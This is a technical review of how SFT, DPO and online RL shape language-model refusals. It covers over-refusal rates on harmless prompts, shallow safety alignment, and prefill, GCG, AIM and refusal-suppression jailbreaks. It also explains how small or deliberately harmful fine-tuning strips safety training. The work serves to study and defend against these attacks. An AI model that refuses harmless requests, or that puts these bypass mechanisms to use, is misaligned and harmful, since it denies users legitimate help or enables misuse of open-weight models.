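Across these studies, SFT on explicit refusals reliably makes a model refuse more harmful prompts, and the composition of the training data strongly affects how many harmless ones it also refuses. Menezes and colleagues tested composition by varying only the share of general data. When that share rose from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, and the safety rate fell from 100% to 87.5%. They used only 34 harmless and 16 harmful prompts, so the best share is uncertain, but the direction of the effect agrees with the Arabic results.

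The training responses have to be actual refusals. In a pilot, Li and colleagues trained on the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, which are often just the less harmful of two answers. The resulting models refused only 8% to 17% of harmful prompts.

DPO's effect is less consistent, and it can increase or decrease refusals depending on the preference pairs. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on ordinary chat preferences reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points in one SFT model and 6.8 in another. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), over-refusal on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 47.6% to 69.2% after DPO on pairs built for safety. Wang and colleagues' DPO stage, described in the previous section, also lowered ASR but increased over-refusal.

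The studies disagree most about whether DPO can teach refusal to a model that rarely refuses. DPO changed nothing in Manacá, but it removed nearly all of the model's compliance with harmful DataAdvisor requests in Janiak and colleagues' experiment, which also began from SFT without safety data. Both results are compatible with the DPO loss, because DPO succeeds only if training moves the model far enough to overcome its initial preference for complying. Neither paper reports how strong that preference was, so the papers don't establish whether it explains the difference.

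## Prefilling: whether refusal survives a compliant opening

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can prefill its responses. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested prefill attacks on 50 models from six providers and obtained harmful answers from all of them.

### Where safety training changes the model

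*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard explanation and introduced the term "shallow safety alignment". It studied Llama-2 and the first Gemma models, which are now several generations old. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock refusal phrases.

The team then made the pretrained base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with a two-word refusal and to 2.1% with a longer one. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed on ordinary requests just by making the model start one.

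To find where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer y_l to each request and computed, at each position k,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{l,<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{l,<k})\big)$$

The divergence at token k measures how much the two models' predictions for that token differ after both have read the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them, so the safety-trained model predicts much the same text as the base model once it is well into a harmful answer.

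Suppose a base model begins a compliant answer half the time and completes 80% of the answers it begins. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 40%. If safety training cuts the chance of beginning to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the ASR drops to 0.08%. Prefilling the beginning of the answer then raises the ASR to 80%. Prefilling had a similar kind of effect when tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose ASR rose from near zero to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens and 57.0% with 40.

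Because ordinary SFT data and an RL model's own samples rarely include a response that starts to comply and then refuses, Qi and colleagues built such responses artificially and trained on them with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\,y_{l,\le k})\big]$$

where y_w is a refusal and k is the number of harmful tokens before it. In half of the cases k was 0, and in the rest it lay between 1 and 100. With 256 of these recovery examples, mixed with ordinary instructions, the ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after five prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40. On the same set of requests, the ASR under GCG fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

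The KL divergence at later positions also rose, but Qi and colleagues point out that KL measures only how far two models differ, not which is safer. The evidence for safety comes from the attack results, which show that ordinary SFT can make refusals deeper if its data includes refusals that follow a compliant opening. The starting model had already been through Meta's safety training, so the experiment does not show what these recovery examples would do for a base model.

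Later studies found the same pattern in newer models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the divergence for Llama-3.1-8B falls from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. Their prefilling attack succeeded on 90.1% of requests to that model, 96.1% of requests to Qwen3-8B, and only 23.0% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Qi and colleagues measured much higher rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat with other openings and requests, so prefilling rates are comparable only within a study.

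### Why later tokens learn so little

Bach and colleagues trace shallow alignment to token-by-token training. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through longer contexts. On this account, safety training starts to change the model's preferences throughout the response but completes the change only near the beginning. They say this applies equally to SFT, DPO and RLHF, but they did not test the claim by training models with the different methods.

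To locate the unfinished learning, they looked for "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful content. Lowering these tokens' scores during generation cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ASR after a four-token opening from 47.5% to 0.2%.

This procedure needs both models at run time, so the team also built a training method that has a similar effect. The model learns from a teacher whose logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) are 1.2 times the safety-trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates whatever safety training changed. A further penalty pushes down the 100 most base-favored tokens in harmful contexts. The ASR under prefilling changed as follows:

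| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly moved, although those benchmarks would not reveal new refusals of harmless requests.

The results show that resistance can improve a great deal, but they do not establish that token-by-token training is the obstacle. Bach and colleagues also tried SFT on recovery examples with Llama-2-7B-Chat. This SFT uses the same loss they hold responsible, yet it reached an ASR of 0.8%, almost the same as their own method.

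*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation that fits better. It assumes that the later tokens of a response follow predictably from the earlier ones, and shows that gradients at late positions are then small, whatever the alignment objective. In SFT, for example, the gradient on the logit of a training token with probability p has size 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 1%, the gradient is 0.99. Once that word is in place, the next may already have a probability of 98%, which gives a gradient of 0.02. In a recovery example, the refusal comes after text that makes it unlikely, so the gradient is large even 50 tokens into the response. Predictable training text weakens the gradient, and a developer can make the text less predictable by changing the data.

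### What the DPO loss leaves out

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO's gradient puts it at a disadvantage in resisting prefilling. SFT and DPO may therefore differ in how well they resist it, even when trained on the same responses.

Take a refusal y_w and a harmful answer y_l, and let g be the log-probability that the refusal has gained since the start of training minus what the harmful answer has gained. The direction in which DPO moves the weights is

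$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta g}}$$

The weight w, described in the first section, starts at 0.5 and shrinks as g grows. With the β of 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues used, w is 0.12 when g is 4 and 0.007 when g is 10. The loss then saturates, meaning DPO barely updates the model, whether or not the refusal has become likely.

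The next step is to write the gradient in terms of logits. Zhao and colleagues simplify by treating a whole response as a single choice with logit s(y), which gives

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla s(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla s(y')\big]$$

The expectation is the same for both responses, so it cancels in DPO and leaves βw[∇s(y_w) − ∇s(y_l)]. SFT on the refusal keeps the expectation, which pushes down every response in proportion to its probability.

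Suppose that a model refuses 1% of the time, gives one particular harmful answer 90% of the time and writes something else in the remaining 9%. DPO raises the refusal's logit by 2 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 2, so g is 4. The last two columns give the push that each method would apply next:

| Response | Before | After | Next push, DPO | Next push, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1% | 25.9% | +0.060 | +0.741 |
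| Harmful answer in the pair | 90% | 42.6% | −0.060 | −0.426 |
| Everything else | 9% | 31.5% | 0 | −0.315 |

DPO's push started at 0.25 and has fallen to about a quarter of that, although the model still refuses only about one time in four. The share of other responses, which may include other harmful answers, has more than tripled, and DPO does not push their logits up or down. In a real network the responses share weights, so training on one pair could raise the logits of responses outside it.

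Neither problem is specific to prefilling. DPO's weakness to prefilling comes from its loss, which compares the probability of the refusal given the prompt with the probability of the harmful answer given the prompt. The loss doesn't include the probability of refusing after the harmful answer has begun. Training on the rejected answer lowers the probability of harmful tokens at later positions, but it doesn't teach the model what to write there instead.

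DPO may not change the model's behavior at later token positions. If training cuts the probability of the harmful answer's first token from 50% to 0.002%, g reaches about 10 and the updates nearly stop, even if the probabilities of all later tokens are unchanged. A prefilled opening then skips the only token the model has learned to avoid.

### SFT, DPO and a combined loss under attack

Zhao and colleagues' alternative, DOOR, combines two losses. One is SFT on refusals that follow a harmful opening of random length, as in the recovery examples. The other, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model. NPO's effect weakens as the harmful answer becomes less likely, while the SFT loss keeps its full weight. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that matter for refusing, such as "cannot". Zhao and colleagues identify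 these tokens by comparing a DPO-trained model with the reference model.

The team began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It and trained each on 400 harmful prompts. The original safety-trained model wrote the refusals and a jailbroken copy wrote the harmful answers. All runs also included ordinary instructions. The attack success rates were:

| Training | Llama: prefilling | Llama: GCG | Llama: AutoDAN | Gemma: prefilling | Gemma: GCG | Gemma: AutoDAN |
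|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% |

Under prefilling, which SFT's training data imitates, DPO's ASR was about three times SFT's on Llama and six times SFT's on Gemma. Under GCG, DPO did slightly better than SFT on both models. The ranking of these two methods therefore depends on the attack, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that resistance to prefilling is a reliable indicator of overall robustness.

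The SFT arm had recovery examples, but the results table does not show whether the DPO arm did. In the paper's ablation, adding harmful openings to the training data improved both methods, but SFT more. After a harmful opening, refusal tokens were also less likely in the DPO model than in the original model. Some of the gap between SFT and DPO therefore seems to come from the training objective.

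The size of this effect is uncertain because every DPO run used a β of 0.5. With a β of 0.1, the weight w at g = 10 would be 0.27, about 40 times its value with a β of 0.5, so a lower β might have delayed saturation considerably. All the methods also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

The over-refusal figures are hard to use because the test may have included some of XSTest's harmful prompts. The paper counts 350 safe queries in XSTest, which has only 250. The original models refused about 41% of the prompts and the trained ones between 40% and 46%, which is surprisingly high for harmless questions.

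### One loss, two kinds of training content

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of content on six models, keeping the SFT loss and changing only the data. Both arms used refusals of the same 240 harmful questions, and the two datasets had the same number of tokens to within 0.3%. In the standard arm, the other 91% of the tokens were ordinary chat. In the safe-role arm, most of the text was answers to questions about personality and values, written by a larger model playing an honest and kind character. The larger model also turned those questions into everyday scenarios and answered them, and it wrote the refusals in character.

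The attack prefilled one agreeable sentence. Each cell below gives the average ASR on three sets of harmful requests, first without prefilling and then with it:

| Starting model | No further training | Standard SFT | Safe-role SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.7% / 59.6% | 2.0% / 41.3% | 1.2% / 19.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 74.0% / 75.9% | 6.5% / 65.1% | 1.1% / 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.0% / 70.4% | 3.1% / 42.6% | 0.9% / 16.5% |
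| LRC-4B | 12.8% / 24.7% | 0.2% / 12.7% | 0.2% / 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.4% / 22.5% | 0.3% / 17.2% | 0.2% / 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.0% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 6.7% | 0.0% / 1.9% |

On the first four models, which the paper classes as base models, both kinds of SFT nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests made without prefilling. With prefilling, the safe-role models' ASR was always less than half that of the standard models. Greater caution does not explain this difference, because the safe-role versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma and Llama fully answered between 36% and 54% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 24% to 30% for the standard versions, and the two versions of LRC-4B were about equal. Even the higher rates are low for a usable assistant.

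A model can still have a low ASR under prefilling because it is cautious in general. When Pang and colleagues removed the everyday scenarios, so that refusals made up a larger share of the data, the safe-role Gemma model's ASR under prefilling was 4.4%. But it fully answered only 9.6% of the harmless questions, compared with 42.0% when the scenarios were included.

Results were mixed for the instruction-tuned models. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, safe-role SFT left the model more vulnerable to prefilling than either standard SFT or no further training. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, standard SFT weakened the model's already good resistance, while safe-role SFT preserved it. Pang and colleagues suggest that a model with an established way of responding is harder to move into a new role.

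With the loss, starting model and harmful questions held fixed, the content of the training data alone changed the Gemma model's ASR by 42 points. This is strong evidence, at least for base models, for the data view's claim that the effect of SFT depends on its data. It is weaker evidence for Pang and colleagues' own explanation, that the models adopt the safe role as a lasting character. The safe-role data contained much less ordinary chat, which consists largely of helpful answers and so may teach a model to continue any answer that starts helpfully. A third arm combining ordinary chat with refusals in character would help distinguish these explanations.

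Another SFT recipe has the model draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that prefilling lowered this model's average safety by only 3.68%, and that it remained safer than a DPO-trained baseline. However, the prefilled text was a statement that the model would verify its answer's safety, which is much gentler than an opening that agrees to help.

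### Online RL under prefilling

If the on-policy view is right, an RL-trained copy should recover from a compliant opening more often than an SFT or DPO copy. A brief literature search found no study that tests this by training one checkpoint with all three methods. Kim and colleagues trained suitable models for TARS, but the four attacks in their main comparison did not include prefilling.

Pang and colleagues report one online RL run alongside their SFT models. They applied PKU-SafeRLHF, which combines a reward for helpfulness with a cost for harm, to LRC-4B. The model's ASR under prefilling rose from 24.7% to 52.4%, while standard SFT lowered it to 12.7%. This comparison is weak evidence about online RL because the run used 1% of the usual data and lasted under four minutes on four processors. It also didn't improve safety without prefilling, where the average ASR was 37.2% before training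 and 37.4% after. In this experiment, a very small RL budget did worse than a small SFT budget, and there was no DPO arm.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) has fuller RL results. Its test prefills reasoning models with unsafe reasoning of their own, cut off at various lengths. The scores compare the starting models with three online RL methods: DAPO, which is a variant of GRPO, RECAP, and Self-ReSET itself, which trains models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. Higher scores are safer, and each cell gives the score for the shortest prefix and then for the full unsafe reasoning:

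| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 13.7 / 8.4 | 17.9 / 13.0 | 7.5 / 2.8 |
| DAPO | 31.3 / 11.5 | 52.8 / 22.0 | 56.6 / 40.6 |
| RECAP | 38.9 / 14.5 | 72.4 / 40.7 | 60.4 / 40.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8 / 39.7 | 82.1 / 63.4 | 87.7 / 81.1 |

DAPO helped on all three models, so online RL can teach some recovery. On the distilled Qwen model, however, most of this benefit disappeared as the prefix grew, and at one intermediate length the trained model scored slightly below the untrained one. Self-ReSET did far better everywhere, but the test closely matches the skill it trains.

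The pattern resembles that for SFT, where recovery examples made a large difference. It suggests that learning from fresh samples is not enough to make refusals deep, and that the samples must also include harmful openings from which the model can recover. A fair test of the on-policy view would therefore give the SFT, DPO and RL copies the same harmful openings during training and let the RL copy write its own continuations.

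## Further fine-tuning: whose refusals last

How much safety a model loses in further fine-tuning may depend on how its developer taught it to refuse and on the objective of the later training. The three views disagree about the effect of the original safety training, so a study that varies only the later training can't settle their disagreement.

### SFT and DPO after a hundred harmless examples

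Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Two of their models learned to refuse by SFT, on 256 or 10,000 examples, and another learned by DPO. Their ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, changed as follows:

| Extra safety training | Before later training | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
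|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20% | 75.40% | 71.20% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0.00% | 85.70% | 74.80% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 0.00% | 59.60% | 67.60% |
| DPO | 0.00% | 66.96% | 67.88% |

After further fine-tuning on 100 examples, the DPO model's ASR is 18.7 points below that of one SFT model and 7.4 points above that of the other. The two SFT models differ by 26.1 points, so the amount of safety data mattered more here than the choice between SFT and DPO.

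Guo and colleagues conclude that this fragility does not come from any particular alignment algorithm. Their DPO run shows that DPO does not protect against this treatment, but it is weak evidence that SFT and DPO are equally durable, because the two runs used different settings. SFT ran for five passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and DPO ran for two passes at 10⁻⁶. They also list the lack of PPO-trained models as a limitation.

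A bigger problem is that even the smallest amount of further fine-tuning was too large to distinguish the methods. The DPO model's ASR was almost the same after 100 examples as after 5,000, so its refusals had already collapsed by the first measurement. One model might have kept refusing for 80 examples and another for only eight, and the table would not show the difference.

The later training also badly damaged general performance. Llama without extra safety training scored 68.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score fell to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. A company would be unlikely to deploy such a model. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, MMLU was still 65.3% after 5,000 examples. The ASR fell from 6.2% to 2.4% after 100 examples, then rose to 44.8% after 5,000. A comparison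 under this milder training could have shown whether refusals from SFT or DPO last longer, but the paper reports no LoRA run for the DPO model.

### Final safety and safety lost

A safety method can lose the most safety during later training and still leave the model safer than the other methods do. This happened in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, which compares DPO with several kinds of steering. Steering changes a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its weights. All the methods used the same amount of safety data, and the researchers then fine-tuned three models on a cleaned version of Alpaca.

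They tested two jailbreaks. AIM relies on role-play, and refusal suppression tells the model not to refuse in the usual ways. The table gives the average ASR over the three models, with flow-based steering as the strongest of the steering methods:

| Safety method | AIM, before / after | Refusal suppression, before / after | Average rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.1% / 73.5% | 28.8% / 39.4% | 21.5 |
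| Flow-based steering | 30.8% / 60.2% | 19.8% / 35.8% | 22.7 |
| DPO | 2.7% / 43.6% | 1.7% / 14.9% | 27.1 |

DPO had the lowest ASR under both attacks, before and after fine-tuning, but its ASR also rose the most on average. That rise came mainly from AIM. Under refusal suppression, steering's ASR rose slightly more than DPO's.

The two rankings can differ partly because a rise in percentage points depends on the model's starting ASR. Suppose later training multiplies every model's odds of complying by 20. An ASR of 2% becomes 29%, one of 30% becomes 90%, and one of 80% becomes 99%. The rises are 27, 60 and 19 points, although training changed the odds equally in all three models. The least protected model shows the smallest rise because an ASR of 80% can increase by at most 20 points.

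The ranking changes with the measure of loss. DPO lost the most under both attacks when loss is measured by the odds of complying, which rose about 28-fold under AIM and tenfold under refusal suppression, compared with 3.4-fold and 2.3-fold for steering. But DPO looks much more durable when compared with the unprotected model given the same fine-tuning. Under AIM, DPO's ASR was 38.4 points below that model's before fine-tuning and 29.9 points below afterwards, so DPO kept 78% of its advantage. Under refusal suppression, it kept 90%.

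The final ASR matters most to someone choosing a model to fine-tune, provided that the candidates refuse similar numbers of harmless requests, as they did here. After fine-tuning, the DPO models refused 17.5% of harmless questions and the unprotected models refused 16.9%, so DPO's remaining protection was more than general caution. The study can't show whether refusals from DPO are harder to train away than those from another method, because the steered models started with a much higher ASR and the study had no SFT or RL arm.

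A lower ASR at the start does not guarantee a lower one at the end, either. In the LoRA runs by Guo and colleagues, the ASR at the start, after 100 harmless examples and after 5,000 was:

| Extra safety training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% / 2.4% / 44.8% | 7.3% / 4.5% / 9.1% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0.0% / 24.5% / 58.8% | 0.0% / 0.1% / 21.2% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 0.0% / 11.0% / 31.2% | 0.0% / 2.5% / 16.7% |

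In five of the eight comparisons after fine-tuning, the model with extra safety training was less safe than the same model without it. On Qwen, fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples raised the ASR by less than two points for the model without extra safety training, but from zero to more than 16% for both SFT models. These figures are averages over only two random seeds, so the result needs repeating. The result suggests that refusals added by a short round of SFT can be less durable than those a developer has already trained in. The cause is unclear, since the developers' training differed from the extra SFT in data and scale, and probably in method.

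### Training refusals to withstand later changes

On the on-policy view, refusals learned through online RL should last longest. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* has no SFT or DPO arm to compare with RL, but it does show how much durability can vary among models trained by RL. FRPO, the paper's variant of GRPO, aims for a model whose reward stays high after later training, whatever that training is:

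$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\;\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim Q}\,[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in safety training and Q is a model that later training might turn it into. The limit ρ caps how far Q can be from π, averaged over prompts. The inner minimum is the lowest reward of any Q within that limit, and safety training adjusts π to raise it.

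No one could search through every possible Q, but the minimum has a known form. For a fixed λ, and leaving out a constant, the first term becomes

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

The researchers set λ by hand. A small λ guards against large changes to the model. As λ grows, the expression approaches the average reward, which GRPO maximizes.

Suppose one model earns a reward of 0.9 for every response to a harmful prompt, and another earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.9, so GRPO's reward term does not favor either. With λ at 0.2, the FRPO expression is 0.9 for the first model but only −0.2 ln(0.9e⁻⁵ + 0.1) = 0.45 for the second. The second model already gives some harmful answers, and later training only has to make them more common.

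In practice, this shifts training toward prompts on which the model seldom fails. With eight samples per group, rewards of 0 or 1, and λ at 0.2, switching from GRPO to FRPO nearly quadruples the weight of a group with one compliant answer relative to an evenly split group. This comparison uses the study's version of GRPO, which does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. The usual division also favors the group with one compliant answer, by a factor of about 1.5, so ordinary GRPO may be slightly more durable than the version tested.

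The researchers trained instruction-tuned Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with both algorithms, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They adjusted the KL penalty so that the models ended at about the same distance from their starting points.

The models began equally safe, but the FRPO models kept more of their refusals after SFT on either Alpaca or GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. GSM8K is the fairer test, because the researchers chose λ by checking how well the models stayed safe after SFT on Alpaca.

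The FRPO models did not keep their refusals simply by learning less. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.4% to 55.5% after GRPO and from 48.7% to 56.2% after FRPO. This check is necessary because a model whose general helpfulness has collapsed can appear less harmful. This happened with Llama-3-TAR, a comparison model trained to resist tampering, during math fine-tuning.

FRPO's advantage was less clear when the later training was also RL, in this case GRPO with a reward for helpfulness on 15,000 ordinary prompts. Responses became longer, including those to harmful requests, and all the models became less safe. Lower values of λ preserved more safety but gave up some helpfulness, so no model was best on both.

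A further experiment, on mathematics, does have exact figures. After RL on math problems, nearly all the models scored about 73% on the MATH500 test. Further fine-tuning on code then cut the GRPO model's score to 42.3% and the best FRPO model's to 64.5%, while both scored about 62% on a coding test. That FRPO model was the best of seven, each trained with a different value of λ. All seven scored above GRPO, but the lowest by only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

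These results show that sampling from the current model does not by itself make refusals durable. The GRPO and FRPO models both learned from their own samples and stayed about equally close to their starting points, so the small KL divergence that *RL's Razor* emphasizes can't explain the difference between them. Ordinary GRPO may still produce more durable refusals than SFT or DPO does, but this experiment doesn't test that.

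### Late refusals and lasting refusals

The recovery examples described in the previous section teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether that ability survives further training. A Gemma-2-9B model trained this way refused about 90% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens of a harmful answer, but after 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, that fell to about 10%. On one set of requests, ordinary safety-trained models in the same study refused less than 10% of the time after just 25 prefilled tokens, so brief, harmless fine-tuning seems to have removed nearly everything the recovery examples had added.

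A model can therefore be able to refuse deep into a response and still lose that ability after a small change to its weights. Recovery examples do nothing to keep later updates from undoing what the model learned from them. Fine-tuning on Alpaca may be especially likely to undo it, because Alpaca's answers nearly always continue the way they began.

Some information about harm remains in the model's activations after further fine-tuning. Partway through a response, Zhang and colleagues inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, and they trained a linear classifier on the activations at those tokens. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the classifier still detected more than 99% of harmful responses that began with 100 prefilled tokens. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, a similar classifier blocked harmful responses from a DPO-trained Qwen2.5-14B after harmless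 fine-tuning and cut its average ASR under jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%. But a classifier is an added safeguard, so anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can switch it off.

Guo and colleagues similarly argue that later training leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the final layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. As evidence, they report that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0%. Starting the response with a refusal phrase, without any retraining, also cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one trained on 10,000.

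Neither result is strong evidence that the original safety training survived. As the previous section showed, even a pretrained model with no safety training will usually continue a refusal once it has started one. The retraining test also lacked a control model that had never learned to refuse, and such a model might have learned almost as quickly from a handful of examples.

The paper's main measurement has a similar weakness. It tracks how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights, by calculating

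$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^{\top}\Big),\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where y_i is a refusal of the harmful request x_i and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. A high value means that a small change to the weights, in the worst direction, can greatly change the probability of a refusal. After 100 harmless examples, this value rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer. The corresponding value for answers to science questions, in a model trained on them, rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues take this increase as the reason that refusals collapse.

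The collapse could equally have caused the increase. The gradient on a token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability (see the previous section). If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, this gradient becomes four times as large and its square 16 times as large. The measure would therefore rise as refusals became less likely, even if nothing else changed.

In a third test, Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the lost first-token preference for refusing, but that preference is calculated directly from those activations, so a figure close to 100% was almost certain. They ran these analyses on SFT models, so the explanation doesn't help predict whether refusals from DPO or RL would last longer.

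### The objective of the later training

A company that adapts someone else's model can't redo the original safety training, but it can choose how to train the model next. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives for teaching models mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Three were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The others were variants of ordinary fine-tuning:

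- KL-regularized fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.
- Conditional fine-tuning marks the training data with control tokens, such as one for safe responses.
- Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for undesirable behavior to some training prompts, so that the model may learn to connect that behavior with being asked for it.

The researchers tested the models with five prompt-based jailbreaks. The objectives gave similar attack success rates (ASRs) after little training, but with more training, SFT and DPO made Llama 3.1 more vulnerable than the other objectives did. After 800,000 tokens of training on GSM8K, the ORPO model had an ASR of 8.7% and answered 60.0% of the math problems correctly. The inoculation model had an ASR of 9.3% and answered 73.5% correctly, so it learned much more math and was almost as safe.

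Averaged over all amounts of training, however, the pattern mostly disappears. On GSM8K, ORPO still had the lowest mean ASR, at 6.8%, but SFT came second at 8.5% and KL-regularized training was worst at 11.5%. On each of the other three subjects, the six objectives were within 1.6 points of one another, no more than the margin of error on each figure. The paper's claim that the objective drives safety therefore depends on the runs with the most training. Its claim that KL regularization limits the damage is especially hard to reconcile with the GSM8K average. The KL penalty's weight of only 0.001 may have been too small to restrain the model much.

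DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe responses marked as rejected, while SFT did not, so ORPO's low ASR may come partly from additional safety training. The rejected responses can't fully explain it, because DPO trained on them too and still became nearly as vulnerable as SFT. ORPO's supervised term may have helped, as Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest.

The choice of harmless examples can also matter. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those from harmful data. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the ASR of the model trained on 256 safety examples to 54.2%, while fine-tuning on 100 random examples raised it to 83.0%. A second selection method was less reliable, and gave a higher ASR than random selection for the model trained on 10,000 safety examples.

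None of these experiments compares online RL with SFT as the later training. In the forgetting experiments described earlier, later GRPO did less damage than later SFT. The FRPO helpfulness runs show that later RL can still weaken refusals, so a company would have to check what its reward encourages.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, studied deliberately harmful fine-tuning. They applied four kinds of SFT, along with DPO and ORPO, to four released models, then tried to restore safety to two of them with the same six methods. ORPO was best at removing refusals and DPO was generally best at restoring them, although DPO also made Llama 3.1 less capable. Attempts to restore safety sometimes made a model less safe, as three of the six methods did to Gemma 2 after an attack on it had failed.

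ORPO was therefore among the best objectives for preserving refusals in one study and the best for removing them in the other. The two results are compatible because the unsafe responses were the rejected ones in Vennemeyer and colleagues' preference pairs and the preferred ones in the attack's. The effect of an objective on existing refusals depends on the data used with it, which is similar to the data view of the original safety training.

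### Comparing models that different developers released

Gemma 2 lost its refusals only when the attack used ORPO, while the other three models were much easier to change. It is unclear whether Gemma's original safety training explains this, because differences between released models have many possible causes.

The same problem affects *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, a paper by Gong, Ran and colleagues from the 2025 NDSS security conference. They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, Beaver-7B-v1.0 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which they chose because their developers had used different alignment strategies. All three models could lose much of their ability to refuse while performing well on ordinary tasks, and SFT on harmful data was the most effective attack. This is good evidence that the weakness is not confined to one strategy.

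This comparison can't show which strategy's refusals last longest, because the three models also differ in their pretraining and in the content and amount of their safety data. Mistral also comes with a default system prompt meant to make its answers safe, which anyone who downloads the model can delete. Any of these differences could make one model's refusals outlast another's, and three models are too few to separate their effects.

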